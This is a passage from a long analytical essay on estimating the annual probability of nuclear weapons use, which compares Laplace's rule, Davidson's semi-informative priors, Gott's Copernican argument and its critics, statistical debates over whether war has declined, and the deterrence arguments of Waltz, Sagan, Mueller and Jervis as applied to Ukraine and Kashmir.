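Earlier years may also be poor evidence about the present because the risk has changed. One way to allow for this is to give each year slightly less weight than the one after it. If the weight falls by 2% for each year back, 81 years count as much as 40 recent ones, and Laplace's rule gives 2.4%. If it falls by 5%, they count as much as 20, and the rule gives 4.6%. As with a late start date, the estimate rises because there is less evidence to move it away from the prior.

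Discounting handles changes whose direction is unknown. When the direction is known, it is better to include the change in the exposure, as the count of states does. But the known changes point in different directions, since the number of nuclear-armed states has risen while the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

False alarms don't follow a single trend either. Baum and colleagues expect those from faulty equipment to become rarer as technology improves, if governments buy sensibly. Alarms from human error depend more on training and morale. Military exercises that look like preparations for an attack are more common when tensions are high, while scientific rockets and other civilian events cause alarms at about the same rate in all periods. A single figure for annual risk combines all of these trends.

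### Splitting the event into steps

Baum and colleagues divide nuclear war into 14 pathways. In six, a state strikes first, knowing it is not under nuclear attack. These can start from a war between the main parties, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and each can escalate on purpose or by accident. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and thinks it is retaliating. Four of these start with a real explosion, such as a terrorist bomb or an accident, and four with a false alarm.

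Their formula for the total annual rate is

λ = λ(threat) × P(threat) + λ(false) × P(false)

Here λ(threat) is how often a serious threat arises, and P(threat) is the chance that such a threat leads to a deliberate first strike. The other two terms are the equivalents for false beliefs that a nuclear attack is under way. High tension tends to raise all four terms. If each doubled in a tense year, the total would quadruple.

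This approach is attractive because the early steps have happened, so there are events to count. Hellman's 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, covers wars that grow out of a crisis like that of 1962. In the model, events that could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year, a third of them become crises, and each crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use per year. Hellman also gives nuclear use a 10% to 50% chance of escalating to full-scale war, so the annual chance of such a war is 0.02% to 0.5%.

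But the rate of 0.06 a year comes from only three events, and Baum and colleagues point out that there could easily have been one or six. Three events in fifty years are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 0.18 a year.

The later steps have no record, and estimates of their likelihood vary widely. In a critique of Samotsvety's forecast, Scoblic argued for starting with the chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia, because their many past confrontations stayed limited. Scoblic put that chance at 5% over a year and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%, for a combined chance of 1.25%. The 25% was a blend of Scoblic's own judgment and nuclear experts' estimates, which ranged widely. Splitting the event into steps shows where the uncertainty is but doesn't remove it.

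### Choosing the prior, the trial and the start date together

The fullest treatment of these choices is in a technology forecast, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson asked when researchers would build artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. Davidson deliberately ignored how close the technology seemed and used little more than the start of the field in 1956, the growth of the effort since then, and the lack of success so far.

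Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given a 91% chance of success within the first ten years, or 99% with monthly trials. The replacement has four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which are the imaginary events that the prior adds. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

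1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

Davidson recommends using comparable cases to estimate the chance that an event happens on the first trial. For artificial general intelligence, these cases included other ambitious research programmes and famous mathematical conjectures, and they suggested a chance between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year. The count should leave out the period when failures were uninformative, and if it still reaches far back, early years should get less weight. For example, if years are weighted by world population, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as 168 trials. No single set of inputs is clearly right, so Davidson gives weight to several, including different kinds of trial, and updates the weights using the record. The central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

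The method carries over to nuclear use quite easily, and Davidson notes that it can apply to political events. With one virtual success, it gives these chances of use next year:

| Assumed chance in the first year | Counting from 1945 | Counting from 1949 | Counting from the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 1/20 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.55% | 0.56% | 0.74% |
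| 1/1000 | 0.093% | 0.093% | 0.097% |

The start date changes the estimate a lot in the top row and almost not at all in the bottom one. Someone who expected a long wait is not surprised by quiet years and learns little from them, so the number of quiet years hardly matters. The first-year chance matters far more than the start date, and changes the estimate thirteenfold even with the full record.

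The first-year chance is easier to choose by thinking about a longer period. With one virtual success, a first-year chance of 1/N gives even odds of an event within N − 1 years. Someone who in 1945 gave even odds of another use within 20 years should now put the annual chance at 1/102, or 1.0%. If they gave even odds within a century instead, it should now be 1/182, or 0.55%. Because these beliefs are about decades, the answer is practically the same whether the trials are days, months or years.

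Davidson also limits the number of virtual successes to between 0.5 and 1. Much smaller numbers make the estimate fall sharply after a few decades of failure, and much larger ones make it barely change. Within this range, someone who began at 1% a year would now estimate 0.38% to 0.55%. The range excludes the earlier figure of 0.11%, which was for someone who held the same 1% very loosely, equivalent to a tenth of a virtual success.

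Spreading belief over several starting probabilities lowers the estimate further. Suppose someone in 1945 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 81 years without nuclear use, the weights would be about 6%, 35% and 59%, and the chance of use in the next year would be 0.32%.

The search for comparable cases is the hardest part to transfer. Davidson thought the available cases were weak even for technology, and Scoblic doubts that nuclear war has even a rough comparison class. Without one, the choice between 1/20 and 1/1000 for the first year depends on judgments about what makes leaders use nuclear weapons or hold back. Someone who puts today's risk at 0.1% a year needs to justify it with such judgments, because the years without nuclear use cannot by themselves lower a higher starting estimate that far. Even 0.1% is about 100,000 times the one in 100 million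 a year that Hellman would accept for a failure of deterrence, and doubts about whether a first use would escalate cannot plausibly account for so large a difference.

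## Arguments from the length of the quiet period

Laplace's rule needs a prior and a choice of trial. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a shortcut that appears to need neither and uses only the age of the thing in question. Gott (1997) recounts in *A grim reckoning* that the idea came on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott was on an ordinary summer holiday and had no special knowledge of East–West relations, so there was an even chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the wall would have three quarters of its life left, which is three times its age at that point. At the end, it would have one quarter left, which is a third of its age. The wall therefore had an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

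### From an age to a forecast

Gott (1993) published the general method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, which used it to forecast how long the human species would last. Applied to nuclear weapons, it has three premises:

1. The run of non-use began in August 1945 and will end at some point.
2. We are looking at it from a random moment in its life, so the share of that life already behind us is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 1.
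3. We know nothing else that bears on how long it will last.

The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume their position is special, and the second premise extends it from place to time. The rest is arithmetic. Call the age so far T. Non-use will last at least t more years only if the share already behind us is no more than T/(T + t). A share that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 has a chance x of being no more than x. So

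P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

With T at 81 years, the chance of another 81 years of non-use is one half, and the chance of another 100 is 81/181, or 45%. Gott's 95% interval excludes the first and last fortieth of the total life, which leaves a remaining life between T/39 and 39T. That is about 2 to 3,160 more years, so the run would end between late 2028 and the fifty-second century.

Gott's rule and Laplace's rule give nearly the same results. The chance that the run of non-use ends next year is 1/82 under Gott's rule and 1/83 under Laplace's. The chance of a further century without use is 44.8% under Gott's rule and 45.1% under Laplace's. Sevilla and Erdil's continuous-time version of Laplace's rule is exactly Gott's formula.

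*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains why Laplace's and Gott's methods give the same answer. Suppose the rate of use is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 up to some maximum K. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of lasting beyond time t is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt). Dividing its value at T + t by its value at T cancels K and gives T/(T + t), the chance that something that has already lasted T years will last t more. The 1.2% from Laplace and the 1.2% from Gott are therefore the same estimate, so their agreement is not extra evidence for it.

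### Things that last longer the older they are

The same curve is also one form of the Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life grows with age. In the usual example, a book that has been in print for forty years is expected to stay in print for another forty. If it is still in print ten years later, it is expected to stay in print for another fifty.

Whether something shows the Lindy effect depends on its hazard, the chance that it ends in the next short interval given that it has lasted until now. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard, so its expected remaining life doesn't depend on its age. Adult humans have a rising hazard, so their expected remaining life falls as they age. The Lindy effect results from a declining hazard, which *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) calls "anti-aging". In the simplest case, the hazard at age t is α/t for some constant α, and lifetimes then follow a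 Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond t is proportional to 1/t^α.

People who invoke the Lindy effect seldom specify a value for α, though the choice matters a good deal. The table applies three values that Ord discusses to 81 years without nuclear use.

| α | What it describes | Chance of use next year | Even odds of use within | Chance of 100 more years without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
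| 1/2 | Sturdiness that drifts up and down at random | 0.6% | 243 years | 67% |
| 1 | Median remaining life equals age (Gott's rule) | 1.2% | 81 years | 45% |
| 2 | Average remaining life equals age | 2.4% | 34 years | 20% |

As with Laplace's rule, the estimated hazard falls with each year of non-use even if the true hazard never changes, so the fall doesn't show that non-use is becoming more secure. Ord also lets the true hazard rise in proportion to the length of the quiet period, with only its scale unknown, and the estimate still falls over time, along the curve for α = 2. One can therefore consistently believe that nuclear use becomes more likely every year and that a longer record of non-use is a reason to expect non-use to last longer.

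The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in later life. It also fades if the hazard cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who thinks the annual chance of use can't be lower than 0.1% while the weapons exist should never put the odds of another 690 years without use above about even, no matter how long the record gets.

Which pattern fits non-use depends on what has produced it, and the plausible causes change in different directions over time. The norm against nuclear use may strengthen with age, since each war that ends without it makes using the weapons a bigger departure from precedent. Procedures may improve as governments learn from false alarms. But memories fade, and during the Cuban missile crisis Donald Trump was sixteen and Vladimir Putin was ten. Treaties lapse, as New START did. Warning systems wear out, and a new system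 may be at its most dangerous before its operators have learned its faults.

The length of the record alone cannot determine today's annual risk. The chance of getting through a period without nuclear use depends on the total hazard over that period, however it was spread. Suppose the total since 1945 has been 0.6, which gives a 55% chance of eighty-one years without use. A constant hazard would have been 0.74% a year. A hazard that began at 1.5% a year and fell steadily to zero has the same total, and so does one that began at zero and climbed steadily to 1.5%. All three make the record equally likely, but they put today's annual risk at 0.74%, zero and 1.5% respectively.

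### Dogs, timers and the random moment

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves concludes that the Copernican premise behind Gott's rule is sound only for something whose age we do not know. If we find a thing in progress without knowing when it began, we can reasonably treat every split between past and future as equally likely. Once we learn its age, the premise no longer applies. We should then rule out all lifetimes shorter than that age and keep our earlier opinions about the rest.

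In Caves's most vivid example, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the cell thirty minutes after a timer starts, and wakes to see that twenty minutes have passed. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a 2/3 chance of at least ten more minutes, when in fact exactly ten remain. The rule also gives a woman turning fifty a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves shows that the rule holds as a forecast only for someone whose prior on the total lifetime was proportional to 1/lifetime², a prior in which no time scale stands out.

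Caves then offered Gott a bet on dogs owned by colleagues in the physics department. Six of the 24 dogs were more than ten years old, and by Gott's rule each of the six had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves proposed to stake $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves's second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), reports that all six dogs had died by the middle of 2008.

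Gott (2007) replies in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. This is correct, but it makes the rule harder to justify for nuclear weapons. There is only one run of non-use, its age is known, and people write about it precisely because it is long. They also ask about it more when they fear it may be ending, as forecasters did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Gott accepts an exception of this kind for a wedding guest, who should not use the rule to forecast the marriage because the guest came specifically to see it begin.

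The estimate depends on whether "random" refers to a year or a person. Gott's 1993 argument is about a random observer, and the number of observers has grown. People have lived roughly 410 billion person-years since 1945, and today's population of 8.3 billion would add as many again in about fifty years. If we count person-years instead of calendar years, the chance of use reaches 50% in about fifty years instead of 81, and the chance of use next year is 2%.

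The third premise, that we know nothing except the age, is harder still to accept. Caves points out that human institutions have obvious time scales, such as a generation or a working life, over which the people who run and believe in them change. He suggests a hazard of (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where T is the age, τ is the time scale and β runs from 0, which gives Gott's rule, to 1, which makes the hazard constant. Caves tried a τ of 60 years for the journal *Nature*. If the same scale applied to nuclear restraint, the chance of another 81 years without use would be 50% with β at 0, 38% with β at 1/2 and 26% with β at 1. Nobody knows whether 60 years is right for nuclear weapons, but assuming it is no less reasonable than assuming no time scale.

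Baseball is a closer parallel, since it also involves waiting for an event to happen again. By 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone a century without winning the World Series, which they next won in 2016. Gott's rule, applied in 2008, implied an even chance that they would go another 99 years without a win. Caves assumed instead that each of the thirty teams had an equal chance every season, which made the probability 3.5%.

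Gott defends the rule by citing its results. On the day the 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. Of the 312 world leaders in power when the paper appeared whose cases Gott could settle, 295 (94.6%) left office within the limits. These results are less impressive than they look, because the limits allow a remaining life of anywhere from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. Ord also shows that using a thing's age as the estimate of its remaining life is too high half the time and too low half the time for any pattern of lifetimes, provided one repeats the estimate throughout each life. This holds even for human beings, although the individual estimates for infants and the very old are absurd. Someone who had applied this method to nuclear weapons every August since 1946 would already know that all the estimates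 up to 1985 were too short.

A better defence is that a wide estimate can be correct even when a narrower one exists. Gott gives the example of Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the paper came out. The rule predicted that Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit of two terms narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. Gott concedes that records of comparable cases give better estimates, and recommends the rule when there are no such records. Nuclear non-use has no comparable cases, so the rule is a defensible starting point. But Laplace's rule provides the same starting point, and the estimate still has to be adjusted for everything that people know about weapons, treaties and leaders.

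### Whether war has declined

The great powers have not fought each other on a large scale since the Second World War, or since Korea if China counted as a great power by then. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it is part of a much older trend, a large fall over the centuries in a person's chance of dying violently. If great-power war really has become rarer, so have the most dangerous occasions for using nuclear weapons.

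Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed the decline in war. They applied methods designed for extreme events to a dataset covering the years 60 to 2015 and found no evidence that either the timing or the size of wars had changed, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019). The disagreement became personal, and the glossary of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) includes an entry on "Pseudo-empiricism or Pinker Problem".

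Their objection depends on the heavy tail of war deaths, meaning that a few wars account for most of the killing. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts battle deaths at 7,900 for the median interstate war since 1823 and 16.6 million for the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Americans' heights follow a similar distribution with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass many tiny ones in a row, but that would not show that there were no giants left.

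Clauset estimates that wars at least as deadly as the Second World War occur once every 161 years on average. At that rate, there was a 60% chance of going eighty-one years without one. By the rule of three, the absence of such a war would become surprising only after about 480 years, in the 2420s.

Smaller wars are more frequent, so they can reveal a change sooner. Clauset studied the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether this could be chance, Clauset ran many simulations that kept the date of every war but drew its size at random from the whole list. The underlying process never changed in these simulations, yet 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long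 and as quiet as the one after 1940. Clauset then extended the simulations forward and found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years after 2003 before it stood out from chance by the usual 5% standard. A complete absence of large wars after 2003 would have shortened that wait by only a few decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled out such an absence.

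The 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch somewhere in 181 years. That is the right comparison if people noticed the long peace only because it was quiet, but the bomb gave them a reason to single out 1945 in advance. If 24 large wars fall at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer fall in the last 64 is about 10%, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a change. Michael Spagat and Pinker had made a related complaint about Cirillo and Taleb, arguing that nobody can conclude there was no change without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. Clauset accepts that a modest decline may have occurred and argues only that a dramatic one did not.

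Later work has looked for when the pattern changed. Fagan and colleagues used a method that doesn't assume any particular date or distribution, and found changes in battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. The change around 1950 supports Pinker. But the 1910 and 1950 changes fall on either side of the two world wars, so they would also be expected if those forty years were abnormally violent and the world then returned to a more usual level of violence.

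Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used Bayesian analysis on 570 wars, including civil wars, between 1816 and 2007. For each candidate year, van Weezel took the share of earlier wars above a given size as the prior, updated it with the later wars, and estimated the probability that the share had fallen. With raw death tolls, the average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 0.66, van Weezel's threshold for a likely decline, and 1947 was the most likely turning point. The test is cautious because the updated estimate still includes all the earlier wars.

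Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to divide war deaths by population. Pinker has good reason to, because his book is about the risk to an average person. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. He adds that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The raw figures are more relevant to nuclear risk, which depends on how often wars start and how far they escalate, and population growth elsewhere doesn't reduce either. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined the two separately in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that states had become less prone to start conflicts after the Cold War, but saw no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow.

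### Rare wars and untested restraint

The annual chance of nuclear use in a great-power war is the chance that such a war starts multiplied by the chance that it then leads to nuclear use. Very different pairs of numbers give the same product. If wars between nuclear-armed great powers have a 0.5% chance of starting each year and half of them would lead to nuclear use, the risk is 0.25% a year. The risk is also 0.25% if such wars have a 5% chance of starting each year and one in twenty would lead to nuclear use.

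The long peace between great powers can distinguish these two cases, which non-use alone cannot do. No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought an open war since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. Seventy-seven years without such a war had a 68% chance if the annual rate was 0.5%, but only a 2% chance if it was 5%. The evidence strongly favours rare wars. It does not show what leaders would do in one, because none has taken place. Citing both the absence of great-power war and the absence of nuclear use as grounds for confidence largely counts the same quiet years twice.

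Clauset's figures also allow a rough estimate based on data from before 1945. If wars on the scale of the Second World War still occur once every 161 years on average, and there is an even chance that the next one would involve nuclear weapons, the annual risk from such wars is about 0.3%. Both assumptions are open to challenge, especially the first. If the long peace among the great powers is due to fear of nuclear weapons rather than luck, the old rate no longer applies.

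## Deterrence as the explanation

If fear of nuclear weapons has kept the great powers from fighting, the number of years without nuclear use matters less than whether that fear will last. Deterrence means creating such fear on purpose. The best-known case for this explanation is *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), in which the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the weapons had helped to keep the peace since 1945 and that their slow spread to more countries was no reason to expect things to get worse.

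### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means that a would-be attacker holds back because the victim could retaliate and do more damage than the attack is worth. Waltz distinguishes it from defence, which makes an attack fail. France's Maginot Line, for example, was a defence because its forts were meant to stop a German army. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles deters by threatening retaliation, but it cannot protect its owner's cities if an attack comes.

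The deterrence explanation is that governments have not used nuclear weapons against an enemy because they feared nuclear retaliation from that enemy or its allies. Waltz also makes the broader claim that the same fear discourages conventional war between nuclear-armed states, since any such war might escalate.

The logic fits in one line. An attacker who weighs costs holds back if

p × L > G

where G is the gain from attacking, L is the loss from retaliation and p is the chance that retaliation comes. If L is a thousand times G, any p above 0.1% is enough. This is how Waltz answers an old objection, that a country whose cities already lie in ruins has nothing to gain by retaliating. That may be true, but no attacker can count on it.

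For the threat to work, four conditions have to hold:

1. Enough of the victim's weapons must look likely to survive a first strike.
2. The attacker must think the victim might really retaliate.
3. Neither side may fire because of a false alarm, an accident or an unauthorised order.
4. The leaders who decide must care about the losses.

Survivable forces make a doubtful warning much less dangerous. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance q that the enemy is about to attack, and that a full attack would do damage L. The expected damage from waiting is q × L. Striking first brings certain retaliation, but only from the weapons that survive, so the damage is r × L, where r is the share of L that those weapons can still inflict. Striking first looks better whenever r is smaller than q. If the enemy's forces are so exposed that r is 10%, a leader who sees a 20% chance of attack has a reason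 to strike. If r is 95%, the leader would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming.

The same calculation shows how deterrence can fail even when everyone acts rationally. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis notes that it can make sense to start a war one expects to lose if the alternative looks even worse.

### Waltz and Sagan on whether states meet the conditions

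Waltz thinks the requirements of deterrence are easy to meet. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to move, and a poor state could deploy ten real ones and ten dummies. An attacker would have to know where every weapon was and be sure that none would be moved or fired before the attack landed. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. The damage needed to deter an attacker is also modest. As US defence secretary, Robert McNamara had wanted to be able to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population, which Waltz calls absurdly high. The ten largest Soviet cities held a quarter of the country's industrial capacity, and to deter the Soviet Union, China only had to look as if it might hit a few of them.

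Waltz also drew on the record, and found it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future". But the record was then only 35 years long, which by the zero-event bound is compatible with a risk of up to 8% a year. His claim elsewhere that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero" therefore has to rest on the logic of deterrence.

Scott Sagan is the main critic of that logic, in *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article. Sagan accepts that stable deterrence is possible if states meet its requirements, but objects that military organisations, not unified rational states, look after the weapons. These organisations follow fixed routines, protect their budgets and pursue narrow goals. Sagan tests this mainly on the United States, where civilian control was strong and the problems should have been mildest.

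In November 1954, five years after the first Soviet test, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. A small Soviet arsenal had made these officers more eager to act soon. President Eisenhower refused to start a preventive war, largely because of what would follow. In June 1954 he had asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

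Nuclear states did not readily build survivable forces either. The US Navy's leaders resisted the missile submarines that became the safest part of the American arsenal, and Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Civilians had to force both to change. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s.

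Safety measures could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, to check whether a break in contact meant a Soviet attack. Nobody had considered that the bomber might crash there and its weapons explode, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

None of these failures led to nuclear use, so Waltz could reply that deterrence works even when its conditions are badly met. This is partly right for China. The Soviet military prepared a possible strike on Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China's arsenal was small and exposed, and the Politburo did not approve it. But Sagan attributes that decision partly to the United States, which put its own nuclear forces on alert. Truman and Eisenhower objected to preventive war on moral or political grounds as well as military ones. Fear of retaliation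 by the intended target was at most one of several causes of restraint.

Sagan expected new nuclear states to be worse at avoiding nuclear use, because their armed forces are often less answerable to civilians. Pakistan and North Korea, the two newest, have not used a weapon in a combined total of about 48 years since their first tests. That record is compatible with a chance of use of up to 6% a year for each country, so it is too short to show whether he was right.

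### What deterrence predicts

If fear of retaliation explains non-use, nuclear-armed rivals should not use the weapons against each other, and they never have. They should also avoid serious wars with each other, which they have mostly done. States should be slow to attack a nuclear-armed country, at least where its most important interests are at stake. However, restraint should be weaker against opponents that cannot retaliate, so one might have expected some use against them since 1945.

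The attacks on nuclear-armed states are the most informative:

| Year | Attacker | State attacked | Attacker had nuclear weapons? | What it attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Egypt and Syria | Israel | No | Land Israel had occupied since 1967 |
| 1982 | Argentina | United Kingdom | No | The Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims |
| 1999 | Pakistan | India | Yes | Indian-held positions in Kashmir |
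| 2024 | Ukraine | Russia | No | Russia's Kursk region |
| 2025 | Iran | Israel | No | Israeli cities, after Israel had struck Iran |

Waltz answers the older cases by arguing that a nuclear threat is believable only when a vital interest is at stake, and that disputed land rarely qualifies. Nobody expected Israel to risk its own destruction for land in the Sinai, or Britain to destroy Buenos Aires over the Falklands. This limit on the theory is reasonable, but it makes the theory untestable if every attack that goes ahead is taken to show that the interest was not vital. It is also unclear that only disputed land was at stake in 1973, because Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights and, as Jervis points out, Israel had no reason to be confident that the Syrians would stop there.

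Ukraine's attack on Kursk is harder to explain away. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but that did not deter Ukraine from invading Kursk, which is undisputed Russian territory, and holding part of it for months.

The threat of retaliation also does not easily explain why nuclear states held back when attacked by states without nuclear weapons, since those attackers could not have answered in kind. Waltz suggests that a state using nuclear weapons could never be sure how other nuclear powers would react. This was a real worry for the United States in Vietnam, because the Soviet Union and China backed its enemy. It explains British restraint in 1982 much less well, and such restraint is the main reason to consider moral and political norms as well.

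### The missing comparison

To say how well deterrence works, one would need to compare two rates:

effectiveness = 1 − (rate of great-power war with nuclear weapons) / (rate without them)

The years since 1945 bear only on the numerator. There is no second world in which the same governments faced each other without the bomb. (For nuclear use itself the comparison would be absurd, because a world without nuclear weapons has no nuclear use.)

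The absence of another war on the scale of the Second World War is good evidence for deterrence only if such a war was likely without nuclear weapons. On Clauset's figures, eighty-one years without one had a 60% chance even if the weapons made no difference. If the weapons made such a war impossible, the chance was 100%. Someone who initially thought these two views equally likely should now give the second a probability of only 62%. That figure would be 88% if great-power wars would otherwise have come every forty years on average.

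The political scientist John Mueller denies that nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war. His 1988 paper, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, gives four reasons why such a war was improbable anyway. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries able to start a new one, had won the last and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over all-out war. Both sides also believed that even a conventional war could escalate into something intolerable.

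Mueller's best evidence is what Stalin knew about the American economy. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks, 12,161 combat vehicles and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting both Germany and Japan. Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the Americans from rearming and coming back. Mueller compares conventional and nuclear war to jumps from the fifth floor and the fiftieth, where the second is more frightening but people who enjoy life avoid both.

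Jervis replies that comparing conventional war to a fall from the fifth floor fails because many people survive conventional war. Most Germans and Japanese lived through the Second World War, and many later prospered. The Allies were better off for having fought. A government planning a conventional war can hope to win, perhaps quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Conventional war is also slow enough to leave time for negotiation, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried less about Khrushchev's intentions than about some human error further down the line.

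Jervis argues persuasively that nuclear weapons made leaders more careful once a crisis had begun. But the Cuban crisis was about nuclear missiles, so it is odd to credit the weapons with its peaceful end without also blaming them for its beginning. Jervis also agrees with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied and that the gains from war had become small. Together, their arguments make it likely that deterrence reduced an already modest risk of great-power war, though nobody can measure by how much.

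Mueller's argument is weakest for states dissatisfied with the status quo. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and in 2022 Russia tried to change its borders by starting the largest European war since 1945.

### Ukraine, Kashmir and Iran

President Putin opened that war with a threat to anyone who interfered and raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces three days later. NATO governments have since armed Ukraine without going to war with Russia, as one would expect if each side deters the other. But the threats stopped neither the arms deliveries nor Ukraine's strikes into Russia, which in June 2025 destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

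The hardest test came in autumn 2022, when Russian forces were retreating and Moscow annexed the regions it occupied and promised to defend them by all available means. According to *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026), outsiders do not know for certain whether Russia considered using a nuclear weapon. Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger. Few accepted that Russia was in such danger when it could end the war by withdrawing. In November 2024 Russia loosened the wording to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

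Even this looser threshold has not led to use. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukrainian and Western actions had already created situations in which the doctrine permitted a nuclear strike, but that Moscow had seen no "direct necessity" for one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks such statements are meant to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026). That is a good reason not to take Medvedev's warnings literally, but his statement still shows that a state can declare its conditions for nuclear use met without acting on them.

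Later that week the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Putin had agreed not to use nuclear weapons (Meduza, *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine*, 2026). The next day a Russian diplomat accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" (Lemon, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO*, 2026).

Several explanations fit Russia's restraint. It may have feared an American response, or seen little military use for the weapons. Podvig stresses the political damage that using them would do. China and India spoke against nuclear use in autumn 2022, and that November the G20 summit declared even the threat of it inadmissible. Podvig concludes that the weapons are essentially unusable, which goes further than the evidence. Russia has lost battles and ships, but its army has not collapsed and nobody has threatened to conquer it. The political scientist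 Barry Posen warned in the war's first days that Russia might escalate to nuclear weapons if its campaign became a military catastrophe. *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, answers that nuclear powers have repeatedly lost wars to states without nuclear weapons, including France in Algeria. But it also says that neither Kyiv nor the West ever sought a Russian catastrophe, so the situation Posen warned about has not yet arisen.

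The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 tested deterrence between two states that could both retaliate. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir in April. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and air strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, and they may have made it easier to start if each government trusted the other's fear of escalation to keep it limited. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility, now called the stability-instability paradox, in 1965.

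Neither country launched a ground invasion, and both stopped fighting after four days, which fits Waltz's view that nuclear-armed states fight only for small gains. But a four-day conflict is a brief test of that view. Adding an eleventh crisis to the earlier illustrative list of ten without nuclear use lowers the estimated chance of use in the next crisis only from 8.3% to 7.7%.

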